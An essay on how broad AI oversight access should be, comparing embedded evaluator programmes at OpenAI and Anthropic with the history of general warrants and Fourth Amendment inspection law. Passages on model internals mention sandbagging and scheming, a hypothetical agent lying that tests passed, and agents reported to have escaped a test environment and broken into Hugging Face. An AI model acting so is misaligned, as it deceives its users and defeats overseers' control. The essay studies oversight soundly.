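# Particularity Requirements for AI Oversight Access: Standing Inspection Rights or Scoped Authorisations?

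## What is being argued about, and what are model internals?

Oversight access is permission to see more of an AI model than its users see. Regulators, outside auditors and developers themselves seek it for frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, because a model's answers may not reveal how it was trained, what it can do, or whether it deceives people. People who agree that someone should have this access still disagree about how broad it should be. It could be a standing right to inspect, or it could be limited to one stated question at a time. American constitutions address a similar problem by banning general warrants, which let officers choose where to search, and requiring each warrant to describe in advance what it covers. Lawyers call this requirement particularity. Nobody appears to have published an account of what it would mean for AI models, so the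 argument has to draw on court decisions and technical papers about other questions.

The disagreement became public in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised much the same. In November OpenAI opened its first programme, which gives four outside organisations access project by project.

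Critics consider this a retreat. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, had already argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model come too late to catch problems that start earlier in development.

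OpenAI answers that it is opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), offers access "based on what each evaluation needs". This is close to a principle of particularity, though OpenAI may not have thought of it that way.

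### What lies behind the outputs

A language model is a very large neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. The network transforms these numbers step by step and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

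The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. Training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts text well, and then until it behaves more or less as the developer wants. The arithmetic is done in layers, and a large model has dozens. In simplified form, each layer computes *f*(*Wh*), where *h* is the list of numbers entering the layer, *W* is the layer's weights, and *f* is a simple fixed function. The result goes into the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. The weights are the same for every user, but the activations depend on the text being processed, and no record of them exists unless somebody chose to keep one.

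The term "model internals" narrowly means a model's weights and activations. More broadly, it also includes unpublished reasoning text and the copies of the model that developers save during training.

An inspector who holds the weights can run the model at will, record its activations, alter it and test the altered copy. Just reading the weights reveals very little, because no single number among the billions corresponds to a trait such as lying. The weights are also the most damaging thing to have stolen, because a thief with a copy has the model itself and can try to train the safeguards out of it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that a compromised remote connection could let attackers take the weights, remove safety controls or insert backdoors. This is one of their reasons for bringing inspectors on to the developer's premises.

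Activations hold evidence about what the model is computing while it answers, and researchers look in them for traces of concepts such as honesty and lying. They can also leak information about how the model is built, though less obviously. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), access to activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights) improves the chance of reverse engineering the model, and perhaps even of recovering some weights. Word probabilities alone can be enough to work out its size and architecture.

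A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. An inspector with a series of checkpoints can ask each one the same question and find out when a deceptive habit appeared, which testing the finished model alone may not show. But every checkpoint is a working model, possibly one saved before safety training, and a competitor could learn a good deal about the developer's methods from a series of them.

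The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, is easier to inspect because it is text. Developers often keep the raw version from users. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside assessors who read it could identify sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) or scheming that might not be visible anywhere else. However, a chain of thought is itself model output, and it may leave out whatever actually determined the answer. Competitors would also like to train on it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that people can already use ordinary query access to distil a frontier model (train an imitation on its outputs). Raw reasoning would presumably make for better imitations.

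An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or editing files over many steps. An agent transcript is the log of its instructions, its actions and their results, often with its reasoning between steps. An inspector can learn from transcripts what the model did, which may differ from what it reported. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and from the safety group Redwood Research found the first set of transcripts too limited and asked for a fuller one. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the incident was so large that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

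Transcripts also contain whatever the agent accessed, which may include source code, passwords and other people's data. Transcripts from a company's own safety tests might also contain hazardous details about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards.

### Three depths of access, and one lie

Suppose a user asks an AI agent whether it ran the tests on a piece of software, and the agent replies that every test passed when it ran none. An inspector wants to know whether the agent lied or made a mistake. That depends on whether the agent had the true answer available when it wrote the false one.

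With black-box access, the inspector sees only inputs and outputs. The inspector can rephrase a question, vary the circumstances and compare the replies with the facts. These tests can show that a reply was false, but they are weaker evidence that the model lied. Grey-box access adds some signals, such as the probabilities of words the model did not choose. If "no" was nearly as probable as "yes", the inspector has grounds for suspicion, although an honest mistake could produce the same probabilities.

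White-box access lets an inspector see the model's weights and activations and train a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to tell honest replies from dishonest ones. To train it, the inspector collects many replies known to be honest or dishonest, records the activations behind each, and fits the classifier to separate the two groups. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations *h*, *w·h* + *b*, with *w* and *b* chosen so that the result is high for lies and low for honest replies. The inspector then runs the probe on the disputed answer. The inspector can also change the activations to see whether the reply changes, or retrain a copy of the model to draw out behaviour it does not normally show.

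Goyal and colleagues ran a lie-detection experiment along these lines on four language models of 24 to 72 billion weights. They started with the text of the reply, then added word probabilities, then the layers one by one from the output inward. Their probes were much smaller than the models, with at most 30,000 adjustable numbers. But a probe depends heavily on the examples it is trained on, and earlier research they cite found that existing detectors systematically miss some kinds of lie.

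Writers define these access levels differently. A simple rule would count any view of weights or activations as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues instead count a read-only view of activations as grey-box, and reserve "white-box" for full access, including the ability to change activations. They list raw chains of thought and checkpoints under black-box access, because the evaluator only sends in text and reads what comes back. An inspector with "black-box" access in their sense may therefore have a good deal of material that the developer has never published. Anyone drafting a permission would do better to list the materials it covers than to rely on these labels.

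### Who inspects, and by what right

A regulator's permission to inspect comes from law. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite the American statutes and rules that place government inspectors at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. A company cannot end such inspections by changing its mind, though courts can limit them.

An outside auditor's permission comes from a contract. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and these restrict much more than access. The auditor may use confidential information only to perform the agreed services, and must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, so what the auditor discovers about such a model is also confidential. OpenAI says that by default it provides models intended to be public or ready for production, and that it gives deeper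 access when an evaluation requires it.

Embedded evaluators are outside auditors who work inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects them to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind those models and speak directly to employees. They will also see and hear things that no document gave them access to. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention overheard conversations and glimpses of systems outside the review's intended scope.

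The developer's own monitor doesn't need permission from a legislature or a counterparty, because the developer owns the model and controls the machines it runs on. A monitor is usually software, such as a second model that reads transcripts or a probe that checks activations while the monitored model is answering. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild (2026)* contrasts internal teams, which may have full white-box access, with external researchers, who often have to rely on black-box interaction.

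A law can require a company to make a contract. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the statute. Amodei proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with embedded evaluators as one of five elements of federal-style AI safety legislation. Under such a law, the same people might do the same work, but a developer would find it much harder to dismiss them.

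### Standing access and scoped authorisation

Standing access is a continuing right to inspect without a new justification for each inspection. A scoped authorisation is permission to inspect for one stated purpose, with limits on material, method and time. If an inspector with standing access notices something odd in a log, they can open the next log immediately, whereas an inspector with a scoped authorisation must first check whether that log falls within the agreed terms and ask for permission if it doesn't.

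Anthropic pledged standing access, which Nolan (2026) reported as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. A METR team had begun to receive this access by October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But Anthropic made the pledge unilaterally and could presumably withdraw it, whereas a full standing right must come from a source the developer does not control.

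Standing access can have limits. International nuclear inspectors have a continuing role, but within declared facilities they may go only to agreed "strategic points". Duration is only one part of scope, and each part can be wide or narrow independently of the others. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and another of OpenAI's four assessors, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which also states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The terms fall into five parts.

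| Part of scope | What it settles | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the inspector is trying to find out | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) |
| Material | What the inspector may see | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected tests; many past transcripts; documents that set out the case for safety |
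| Method | What the inspector may do with it | Work on site with devices that OpenAI provides; run some of Transluce's own tools and tests on the available models |
| Duration | How long the permission lasts | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Use of findings | Where the results may go | OpenAI may request redactions; no publication of results on internal-only models; an unredacted version for the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

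The parts of a permission can vary separately. For example, Transluce may study the internal-only model but may not publish the results. The method can also vary for the same material. An evaluator might work on a model's activations through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or might receive a full copy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so a short permission may allow only a shallow evaluation even if it covers every file.

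Agreeing on the purpose of access does not settle which material it covers either. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access", investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

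Much then depends on who decides whether an inspector gets access that the terms do not clearly cover. Transluce can request more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose instead that the evaluator receive any further information it requests, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares that reason with the evaluator.

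## What was a general warrant, and what does particularity require?

A general warrant left the terms of a search unclear, so the officer who carried it decided how far the search could go. He might choose which houses to enter, whom to arrest or what to take away. Americans wrote their rules on warrants after a series of disputes in Boston and London between 1761 and 1765, in which the warrants were loose in quite different ways.

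### Standing warrants for customs officers

A writ of assistance let a customs officer search any house for smuggled goods. He had to search by day and bring a constable or another officer, but he did not have to tell a court which house he suspected, or why. He could reuse the writ until six months after the reigning king died. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 2* calls these writs "general standing warrants", and they are the closest example in this history to a standing right to inspect.

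English law already had a narrower kind of warrant. Under an act of 1660, an official could issue a warrant to search a house for particular goods after someone swore that the goods had entered the country illegally. The search had to take place within a month of the supposed offence, and anyone injured by a false report could sue the informer. An act of 1662 then mentioned writs of assistance but left unclear whether they had similar limits. The editors doubt that anyone can now establish what Parliament meant. In practice the broad reading prevailed, and the Massachusetts Superior Court began issuing general writs in 1755.

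When George II died in October 1760, the existing writs had six months left, and a group of Boston merchants opposed new ones. At the hearing in February 1761, Jeremiah Gridley argued for the Crown that Parliament had allowed general writs in England and had given colonial customs officers the same powers as English ones. Oxenbridge Thacher, for the merchants, spent most of his time arguing that the Massachusetts court lacked the powers over customs officers held by the Court of Exchequer, which issued the writs in England.

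Thacher's point matters because English practice placed some restraint on the writ's use. Senior customs officers kept the writs and ordinarily required the same grounds for suspicion as a magistrate before letting anyone use one. An officer who searched and found nothing was liable for damages. The Massachusetts Historical Society's editors think these practices probably prevented abuse. If so, a standing power can work tolerably well under good supervision, though the householder had to trust that the supervision existed.

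James Otis, who also represented the merchants, attacked the writ itself. He said that necessity might justify a special writ, but that a general one violated a man's security in his own house, and that an act of Parliament authorising it would be void. The historian Cuddihy notes in *Otis, James, Jr. (1725–1783)* that Otis wanted the court itself to declare such searches invalid. The judges instead asked London about English practice and learned that the Exchequer granted general writs freely. They heard the case again in November and ruled unanimously for the Crown. John Adams, who had watched the first hearing, later traced American independence to Otis's speech. The editors give more weight to customs officers' renewed efforts to obtain writs after 1767, which met resistance across the colonies.

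### The secretary of state's warrants

The London cases were about the press. In 1763 Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, wanted to punish whoever had produced issue 45 of the *North Briton*, a paper hostile to the government. He ordered four messengers, the officials who carried out his warrants, to seize its printers and publishers. His order named none of them, and he issued it before anyone had given him any information.

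One of the people they arrested was a journeyman printer. The messengers held him for about six hours and treated him well. In *Huckle v. Money* (1763), Chief Justice Charles Pratt accepted that £20 might have covered the printer's personal injury, but he upheld the jury's exemplary damages because of the principle at stake. He said that entering a house under a nameless warrant to look for evidence was "worse than the Spanish Inquisition".

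The messengers also searched the house of John Wilkes, a member of Parliament and the main suspect. When they hesitated over his manuscripts and asked for instructions, they were told that "all must be taken, manuscripts and all". Wilkes sued Robert Wood, an official who had gone to the house. In *Wilkes v. Wood* (1763), as reprinted in *The Founders' Constitution*, Pratt told the jury that the government was claiming a power to search wherever the messengers' "suspicions may chance to fall". He also objected that they had made no inventory, so Wilkes could not show which papers he had lost. The jury awarded Wilkes £1,000. According to a fuller report of the case, his counsel had argued that seizing papers was the hardest injury to repair, because no apology or payment could make private matters private again.

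In *Money v. Leach*, a related case that reached the King's Bench in 1765, Lord Mansfield objected that Halifax had left the messengers to work out whom to arrest. "The magistrate ought to judge; and should give certain directions to the officer," he said. But he distinguished cases in which Parliament had authorised general warrants, such as writs of assistance. The English judges who condemned Halifax's warrant therefore left the customs officers' writs in place.

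John Entick's case was different again, because Halifax had named him. Entick wrote for the *Monitor*, another opposition paper, and a bookseller had informed against him in October 1762. The next month four messengers spent four hours searching his house, including a bureau, a writing desk and several drawers, and took away some of his books and papers. The *London Review of Books*' *Entick v. Carrington* recounts that he sued only after the *North Briton* plaintiffs had begun to win.

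Pratt, by now Lord Camden, ruled for Entick in *Entick v. Carrington* (1765). He held that no law allowed a secretary of state to seize a suspect's papers in a seditious libel case. The messengers' lawyers had likened the warrant to one for stolen goods, but Camden answered that the law treated those searches far more cautiously. The owner had to swear that the goods had been stolen and were in a particular building. He also had to attend the search and point them out, and he was liable as a trespasser if they were not there. Halifax's warrant covered every book and paper Entick owned, and Camden remarked that a messenger could hardly exceed it, since "he cannot take more than all".

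The complaint in Wilkes's case was nearly the opposite, that the men sent after the *North Briton* had too much choice. The men sent to Entick had none if they followed their orders exactly. A warrant can therefore be perfectly definite and still far too broad, as an order to inspect every file in a building would be.

Camden also considered whether better procedure could have saved the warrant, for example by requiring proof beforehand, a servant to watch the search and an exact inventory. He thought that if the power had been lawful, the law would have attached such precautions to it long ago. Judges who added them now would be legislating. Safeguards, on this view, limit a power that somebody lawfully holds and cannot supply one that is missing. (A manuscript report held by Lincoln's Inn, one of London's societies of barristers, casts doubt on whether Camden spoke two of the judgment's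 most quoted passages, including one on property as the reason men entered society.)

### From the state clauses to the Fourth Amendment

*Antecedents of the U.S. Bill of Rights* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024) lists eight states that adopted search clauses between 1776 and 1784. The drafters of these clauses had the same abuses in mind but wrote different rules.

| Text | Reason needed | Oath | What a warrant must describe | Warrants covered |
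|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1776 | Evidence of an offence | Not mentioned | The person to be seized and the offence | General warrants |
| North Carolina, 1776 | Evidence of an offence | Not mentioned | The person to be seized and the offence | General warrants |
| Delaware, 1776 | None stated beyond the oath | Yes | The place or the person | All for the oath; general warrants for the description |
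| Maryland, 1776 | None stated beyond the oath | Yes | The place or the person | All for the oath; general warrants for the description |
| Pennsylvania, 1776 | "Sufficient foundation" | Yes | Persons and property, and arguably places | All |
| Vermont, 1777 | "Sufficient foundation" | Yes | Persons and property, and arguably places | All |
| Massachusetts, 1780 | "Cause or foundation" | Yes | The persons or objects of search, arrest or seizure | All |
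| New Hampshire, 1784 | "Cause or foundation" | Yes | The persons or objects of search, arrest or seizure | All |
| Fourth Amendment, 1791 | Probable cause | Yes | The place, and the persons or things to be seized | All |

The *Virginia Declaration of Rights, sec. 10*, came first. It condemns general warrants as "grievous and oppressive" and does little else. An officer needs evidence that somebody has committed an offence, but the evidence need not be sworn. The *North Carolina Declaration of Rights, 1776*, follows Virginia's closely.

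Delaware and Maryland had separate rules for unsworn warrants and general warrants. Under the *Delaware Declaration of Rights, 1776*, any warrant without an oath is oppressive, and a general warrant that does not name or describe the place or person is illegal. Maryland's article 23, in the text kept by the Maryland State Archives, is almost identical. Neither requires a warrant to describe the things to be seized, which is odd so soon after Entick. An officer with a sworn warrant for the right house could apparently take whatever he liked.

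The *Pennsylvania Declaration of Rights, 1776*, begins with the people's right to hold themselves, their houses, papers and possessions "free from search and seizure". It then condemns every warrant that lacks an oath or a particular description, whether or not anyone would have called it general. The *Vermont Declaration of Rights, 1777*, copies this with small changes. John Adams's 1779 draft for Massachusetts introduced the word "unreasonable". Under the *Massachusetts Constitution of 1780, PT. 1, ART. 14*, people have a right to be secure from unreasonable searches, and warrants must "therefore" meet certain conditions. New Hampshire adopted almost all of this wording. The phrase about "prosecutions for criminal matters" in its present article 19 was added later.

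The Fourth Amendment (reprinted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*) has two parts. The first protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". The second provides that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause ...". The amendment doesn't name general warrants, because any warrant that fails these conditions is invalid. Most of the states had said that improper warrants "ought not" to issue, and Congress strengthened this to "shall". Because the amendment binds Congress, it leaves no room for Mansfield's exception for general warrants authorised by statute.

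### What the rule is for

Particularity and its related requirements serve several purposes, which are easy to confuse because a good warrant serves them all at once. The most familiar is to limit the officer's discretion. If a judge has specified the house to search and the objects to seize, the officer cannot search the house next door on a hunch or take a diary because it looks interesting.

Requiring a reason beforehand prevents an officer from searching first and then picking a reason to fit what he found. Entick's case met this condition to some extent, since an informer had made a written statement weeks earlier, but Halifax's first warrant against the *North Briton* did not. The modern standard is probable cause, which the Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026) describes, in the Supreme Court's words, as a kind of "fair probability".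 This standard requires more than reasonable suspicion, but the evidence doesn't have to be more likely than not to be there.

Somebody must also judge whether the reason is good enough. Halifax was a minister in the government that the papers attacked, and he made that judgment himself. The senior customs officers in England may have been careful, but they wanted smugglers caught as much as their subordinates did. Neither the state clauses nor the Fourth Amendment specifies who must issue a warrant, but the Supreme Court has required a "neutral and detached magistrate".

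A written warrant also leaves a record that a court can later check the search against. Camden pointed out that the messengers who searched Entick's house could have pocketed a banknote and gone unpunished, because no independent witness could prove what they took. The Fourth Amendment does not mention an inventory of what was seized, but the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now require one.

An access system can have some of these protections without the others. Transluce's terms at OpenAI set limits and leave a record, but no neutral person rules on its requests for more access.

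### How exact a description has to be

The Supreme Court stated the rule most strictly in *Marron v. United States* (1927). Federal agents had a warrant to seize liquor and equipment for making it, but also took a ledger and some household bills. The Court held that the warrant did not cover the ledger and bills, writing that as to what officers may take, "nothing is left to the discretion of the officer executing the warrant". It still let the government use them, reasoning that the agents had found them during a lawful arrest. The quoted rule also cannot be quite literally true of papers, since someone has to look at a paper to find out whether the warrant lists it.

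In *Stanford v. Texas* (1965), state officers had a warrant for books, records and other written material concerning the Communist Party of Texas. They spent more than four hours in John Stanford's home and took about 2,000 items, including his marriage certificate and a book by Hugo Black, then a Supreme Court justice. They found no party records. The Court unanimously held that this was a general warrant. It said a warrant must describe books with exceptional exactness when officers want them because of the ideas in them. The ACLU's *Brief for American Civil Liberties Union* (2023) still relies on *Stanford* for the principle that a warrant describing one thing does not permit the seizure of another.

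*Andresen v. Maryland* (1976) applied the particularity requirement less strictly. Investigators suspected a lawyer of fraud in the sale of a single plot of land. Their warrants listed many kinds of document about the plot and ended with a catch-all phrase about other evidence of crime. The Court read the phrase as covering only evidence of that fraud. It accepted the long list because proving a complicated fraud can require piecing together many items that reveal little alone. It also recognised that officers searching through papers will see innocent ones, and told them to minimise the intrusion. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that the Court's narrow reading came too late because what mattered was how the officers had understood the warrants during the search.

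In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), Baltimore police had a warrant to search "the third floor apartment" of a building. The floor held two apartments, and the police found heroin in the wrong one before they realised their mistake. The Court upheld the search because the warrant was valid based on what the police knew, or should have known, when they applied for it. But they had to stop searching once they realised the mistake. An error in the description therefore does not necessarily invalidate everything done under a warrant, provided that the officers took reasonable care.

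*Groh v. Ramirez* (2004) shows the limit of this tolerance. A federal agent listed the weapons he was looking for in his application, and a magistrate approved it. But the agent had typed a description of the house in the space on the warrant for things to be seized. The Court held the warrant plainly invalid, even though the agent and the magistrate both knew what the search was for. The details had to be in the warrant, or in a document that the warrant referred to and that accompanied it. Two years later, in *United States v. Grubbs*, the Court added that officers need not show the owner the warrant before they start, so the written details are mainly for the judge who approves the search and the court that reviews it.

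Lower courts apply the particularity requirement with common sense. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which a federal appeals court accepted a generic description of drug paraphernalia because the nature of the business made a precise list difficult. Another appeals court upheld a warrant for a doctor's "patient files" because a detailed affidavit explained the suspected scheme. A third rejected a warrant for business papers that was limited only to evidence of tax evasion. Naming the suspected offence was not enough, partly because officers still had to work out which records would prove it. An order to inspect an AI company's records for "compliance" with a safety statute could fail for the same reason.

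In the 1760s, Wilkes and Entick won damages over bad warrants. Today the usual consequence of a bad warrant is that prosecutors can't use the evidence at trial, unless the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. The risk of losing evidence does little to deter an inspector who isn't seeking a prosecution.

### Did the founders require warrants at all?

Everything so far concerns searches in which officers had a warrant. Scholars disagree about whether the founders intended to require one.

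Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argues that the founders did not require warrants generally. The Fourth Amendment says that searches must be reasonable and that warrants must meet strict conditions, but it does not say that every search needs a warrant. Amar adds that the founders had reason to distrust warrants, because a valid one protected the officer from being sued. Without one, a jury could decide whether the search had been reasonable, and juries had sided with Wilkes and the printers. A Heritage Foundation essay likewise holds that the amendment's purpose was "not to require warrants" but to stop governments from using them to excuse overly broad searches.

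Thomas Davies agrees with Amar that the founders meant to ban general warrants, but disagrees with him about nearly everything else. In a 1999 article, summarised in a Georgetown Law guide to the literature, Davies concludes that the founders did not create a broad test of reasonableness for searches without a warrant. Officers at the time had so little power to search on their own authority that nobody saw much need to restrict it. The guide also lists David Steinberg's even narrower reading (2004), in which the amendment protects only homes. On that reading, it would not cover a company's offices.

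Cuddihy's book-length history of the amendment supports the opposite view. He finds that by 1791 the specific warrant had become the normal American method of search, and that hostility to intrusive searches went beyond general warrants. Massachusetts gives him some support. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Paxton's Case*, the 1761 writs case, the province's legislation had already replaced general search warrants with specific ones. On this view, the founders had little reason to write "get a warrant" into the text because they took the practice for granted.

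The drafting history doesn't settle whether the Fourth Amendment covers searches without warrants. James Madison's first version protected people only from unreasonable searches made under defective warrants. Congress split his sentence in two, so that the ban on unreasonable searches now stands by itself. Congress may have wanted to cover searches without warrants as well, or only to ban bad warrants more firmly. Davies takes the second view.

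The disagreement matters most when an official arrives with no warrant, as regulatory inspectors often do. If the founders only banned loose warrants, a legislature can avoid the duty to describe a search by not requiring a warrant for it. On Amar's reading, the inspection must still be reasonable, and a court might count vague limits against it, but nobody has to write the limits down in advance. If the founders expected officials to get specific warrants routinely, a statute that dispenses with them needs some further justification. Modern courts generally require police to get a warrant before searching a private space for evidence, though they have been more lenient with regulatory inspections.

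## Does the Fourth Amendment limit what a government may inspect at an AI company?

The Fourth Amendment limits government inspections of AI companies, though less than it limits police searches. An agency usually needs a court's permission to enter a company's offices without the company's consent. But it doesn't have to suspect the company of wrongdoing, and in a few industries it can enter without asking a court.

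No court seems to have ruled on the inspection of a frontier model, and lawyers writing about AI and the Fourth Amendment have mostly dealt with other questions. Weaver's *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2018) discusses the search and seizure of AI devices and programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* covers police requests for people's chatbot histories and police use of AI in surveillance. Any answer therefore has to be extrapolated from cases about inspections of apartments, junkyards and hotels.

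### A plan instead of a suspicion

In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the conviction of a Baltimore man who had refused to let a health inspector into his home without a warrant. The Court reversed its position in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). During an annual inspection of a San Francisco apartment building, the manager told the inspector that Roland Camara was living in a ground-floor space. The inspector believed that the building's permit did not allow this. Camara turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city charged him with a crime.

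The Court sided with Camara. It pointed out that a resident with an inspector at the door could not tell whether the housing code required inspecting his home, how far the inspector could lawfully search, or whether the inspector had any authority to be there. He could find out only by refusing entry and risking a conviction. A magistrate could settle these questions beforehand without reconsidering the city's decision to inspect the neighbourhood.

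Camara also argued that the city needed probable cause to believe that his own apartment broke the rules, but the Court disagreed. Nobody can see faulty wiring from the street, and the occupant may not know about it, so a city that waited for suspicion would miss most hazards. The Court held that an inspector has probable cause if the building meets reasonable standards for choosing where to inspect, set by a legislature or agency. Those standards might depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area.

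Like the old general warrants, a warrant of this kind requires no evidence against anyone. The textbook *Administrative Searches* (LibreTexts) calls it "suspiciously similar" to them, except that a judge issues it. But it also identifies the building and limits what the inspector may examine, so an inspector sent to check the wiring may not read the letters on the desk.

On the same day, the Court extended the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a case about a locked warehouse that the fire department wanted to inspect. It added that it did not question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a company may market a product. That remark could matter a good deal for AI, because a law that required inspection before a model's release would resemble those schemes more than a surprise visit.

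*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied the rule to federal workplace safety inspections. The agency's selection process had picked an Idaho electrical and plumbing firm without any complaint against it, and the owner turned the inspector away. A three-judge court ruled for the owner, relying on the two 1967 cases, and the Supreme Court agreed that the agency needed a warrant. The agency could get one by showing that it had picked the firm under a general enforcement plan based on neutral criteria. The Court did not extend its ruling to other inspection statutes, since each has its own enforcement needs and safeguards.

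A neutral plan protects businesses mainly by stopping inspectors from choosing their targets. This works well when there are many possible targets, such as the apartment buildings of San Francisco. But only a handful of American companies train frontier models, and any sensible plan would cover all of them, so the plan would put no real limit on whom the agency inspects. Inspectors would make the important choices after they arrived, when they decided which models, checkpoints and transcripts to examine. An AI inspection warrant would have to settle those choices to give a developer the protection that a neutral plan offers a business like Barlow's.

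Slobogin (2023) proposes a different check on police programmes that affect large numbers of innocent people. A legislature would have to authorise the programme, the agency would have to write rules and defend them in public and in court, and officers would have to apply it even-handedly. Even-handedness is again a weak safeguard when there are so few AI companies. The rulemaking could be a stronger one, because an AI agency would have to explain publicly what it intended to inspect and why.

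### Inspections without a warrant

Businesses in "closely regulated" industries get less protection. The main case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and the record book the state required him to keep. He had neither. The officers searched the yard under a state law that allowed such inspections and found stolen vehicles and parts.

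The Supreme Court upheld the search. It reasoned that someone who enters a heavily supervised trade has less reason to expect privacy there, and that the government has more reason to look. But an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind its regulation of the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
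3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to be "a constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant".

The Court explained the last condition by describing a warrant's two basic functions, which are to tell the owner that the search is lawful and has a defined scope, and to limit the inspectors' discretion. Without a warrant, the statute has to do both, so it must be "carefully limited in time, place, and scope". New York's law let officers examine records, vehicles and parts during business hours. Particularity therefore still applies in these industries, but the legislature sets the limits once for everyone.

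This protection can be fairly thin. New York's highest court had seen the junkyard law as a way for police to look for stolen property without a criminal search warrant. After the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that court's decision in *Burger*, the state court refused in *People v. Scott* (1992) to follow the ruling under New York's constitution. A state AI inspector in New York might therefore need a warrant where a federal inspector would not.

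The Supreme Court took a narrower view of the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to record their guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because an operator could not have a neutral person review the demand before facing a penalty.

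Los Angeles replied that hotels were closely regulated. The Court said that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It found that running a hotel posed no comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and that ordinary rules about licences, taxes and clean linen did not amount to close regulation. Citing a brief from Google, the Court said that if they did, it would be hard to think of a business that did not qualify.

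Justice Antonin Scalia thought the inspection was reasonable because officers could look only at the guest register and had no right to enter the private parts of the building. The majority was more worried about how often they could look. The ordinance didn't limit which hotels officers chose or how many times they visited. Police could check a hotel ten times a day for three months, find nothing wrong each time, and still arrest the owner for refusing the next check.

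On the day of the ruling, Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to be restricting the closely regulated exception. Lower courts have not treated the list of four industries as complete. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard a challenge from a Kansas kennel owner who had to open his premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether his business was closely regulated and, if so, whether the inspections were reasonable.

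Two recent cases come closer to standing access because they involve a continuous supply of data. Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry GPS trackers on their boats. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the boats must share their location whenever they are in the water. The First Circuit upheld the rule as a reasonable inspection of a closely regulated industry. Mealey's *Dismissal Of Lobsterman's Constitutional Challenge To Maine Tracking Rule Upheld* (2025) reports that the court considered the notice given to fishermen and the narrow scope of the data collected an adequate substitute for a warrant. On October 5, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Whittle (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. That refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the tracking rule in place.

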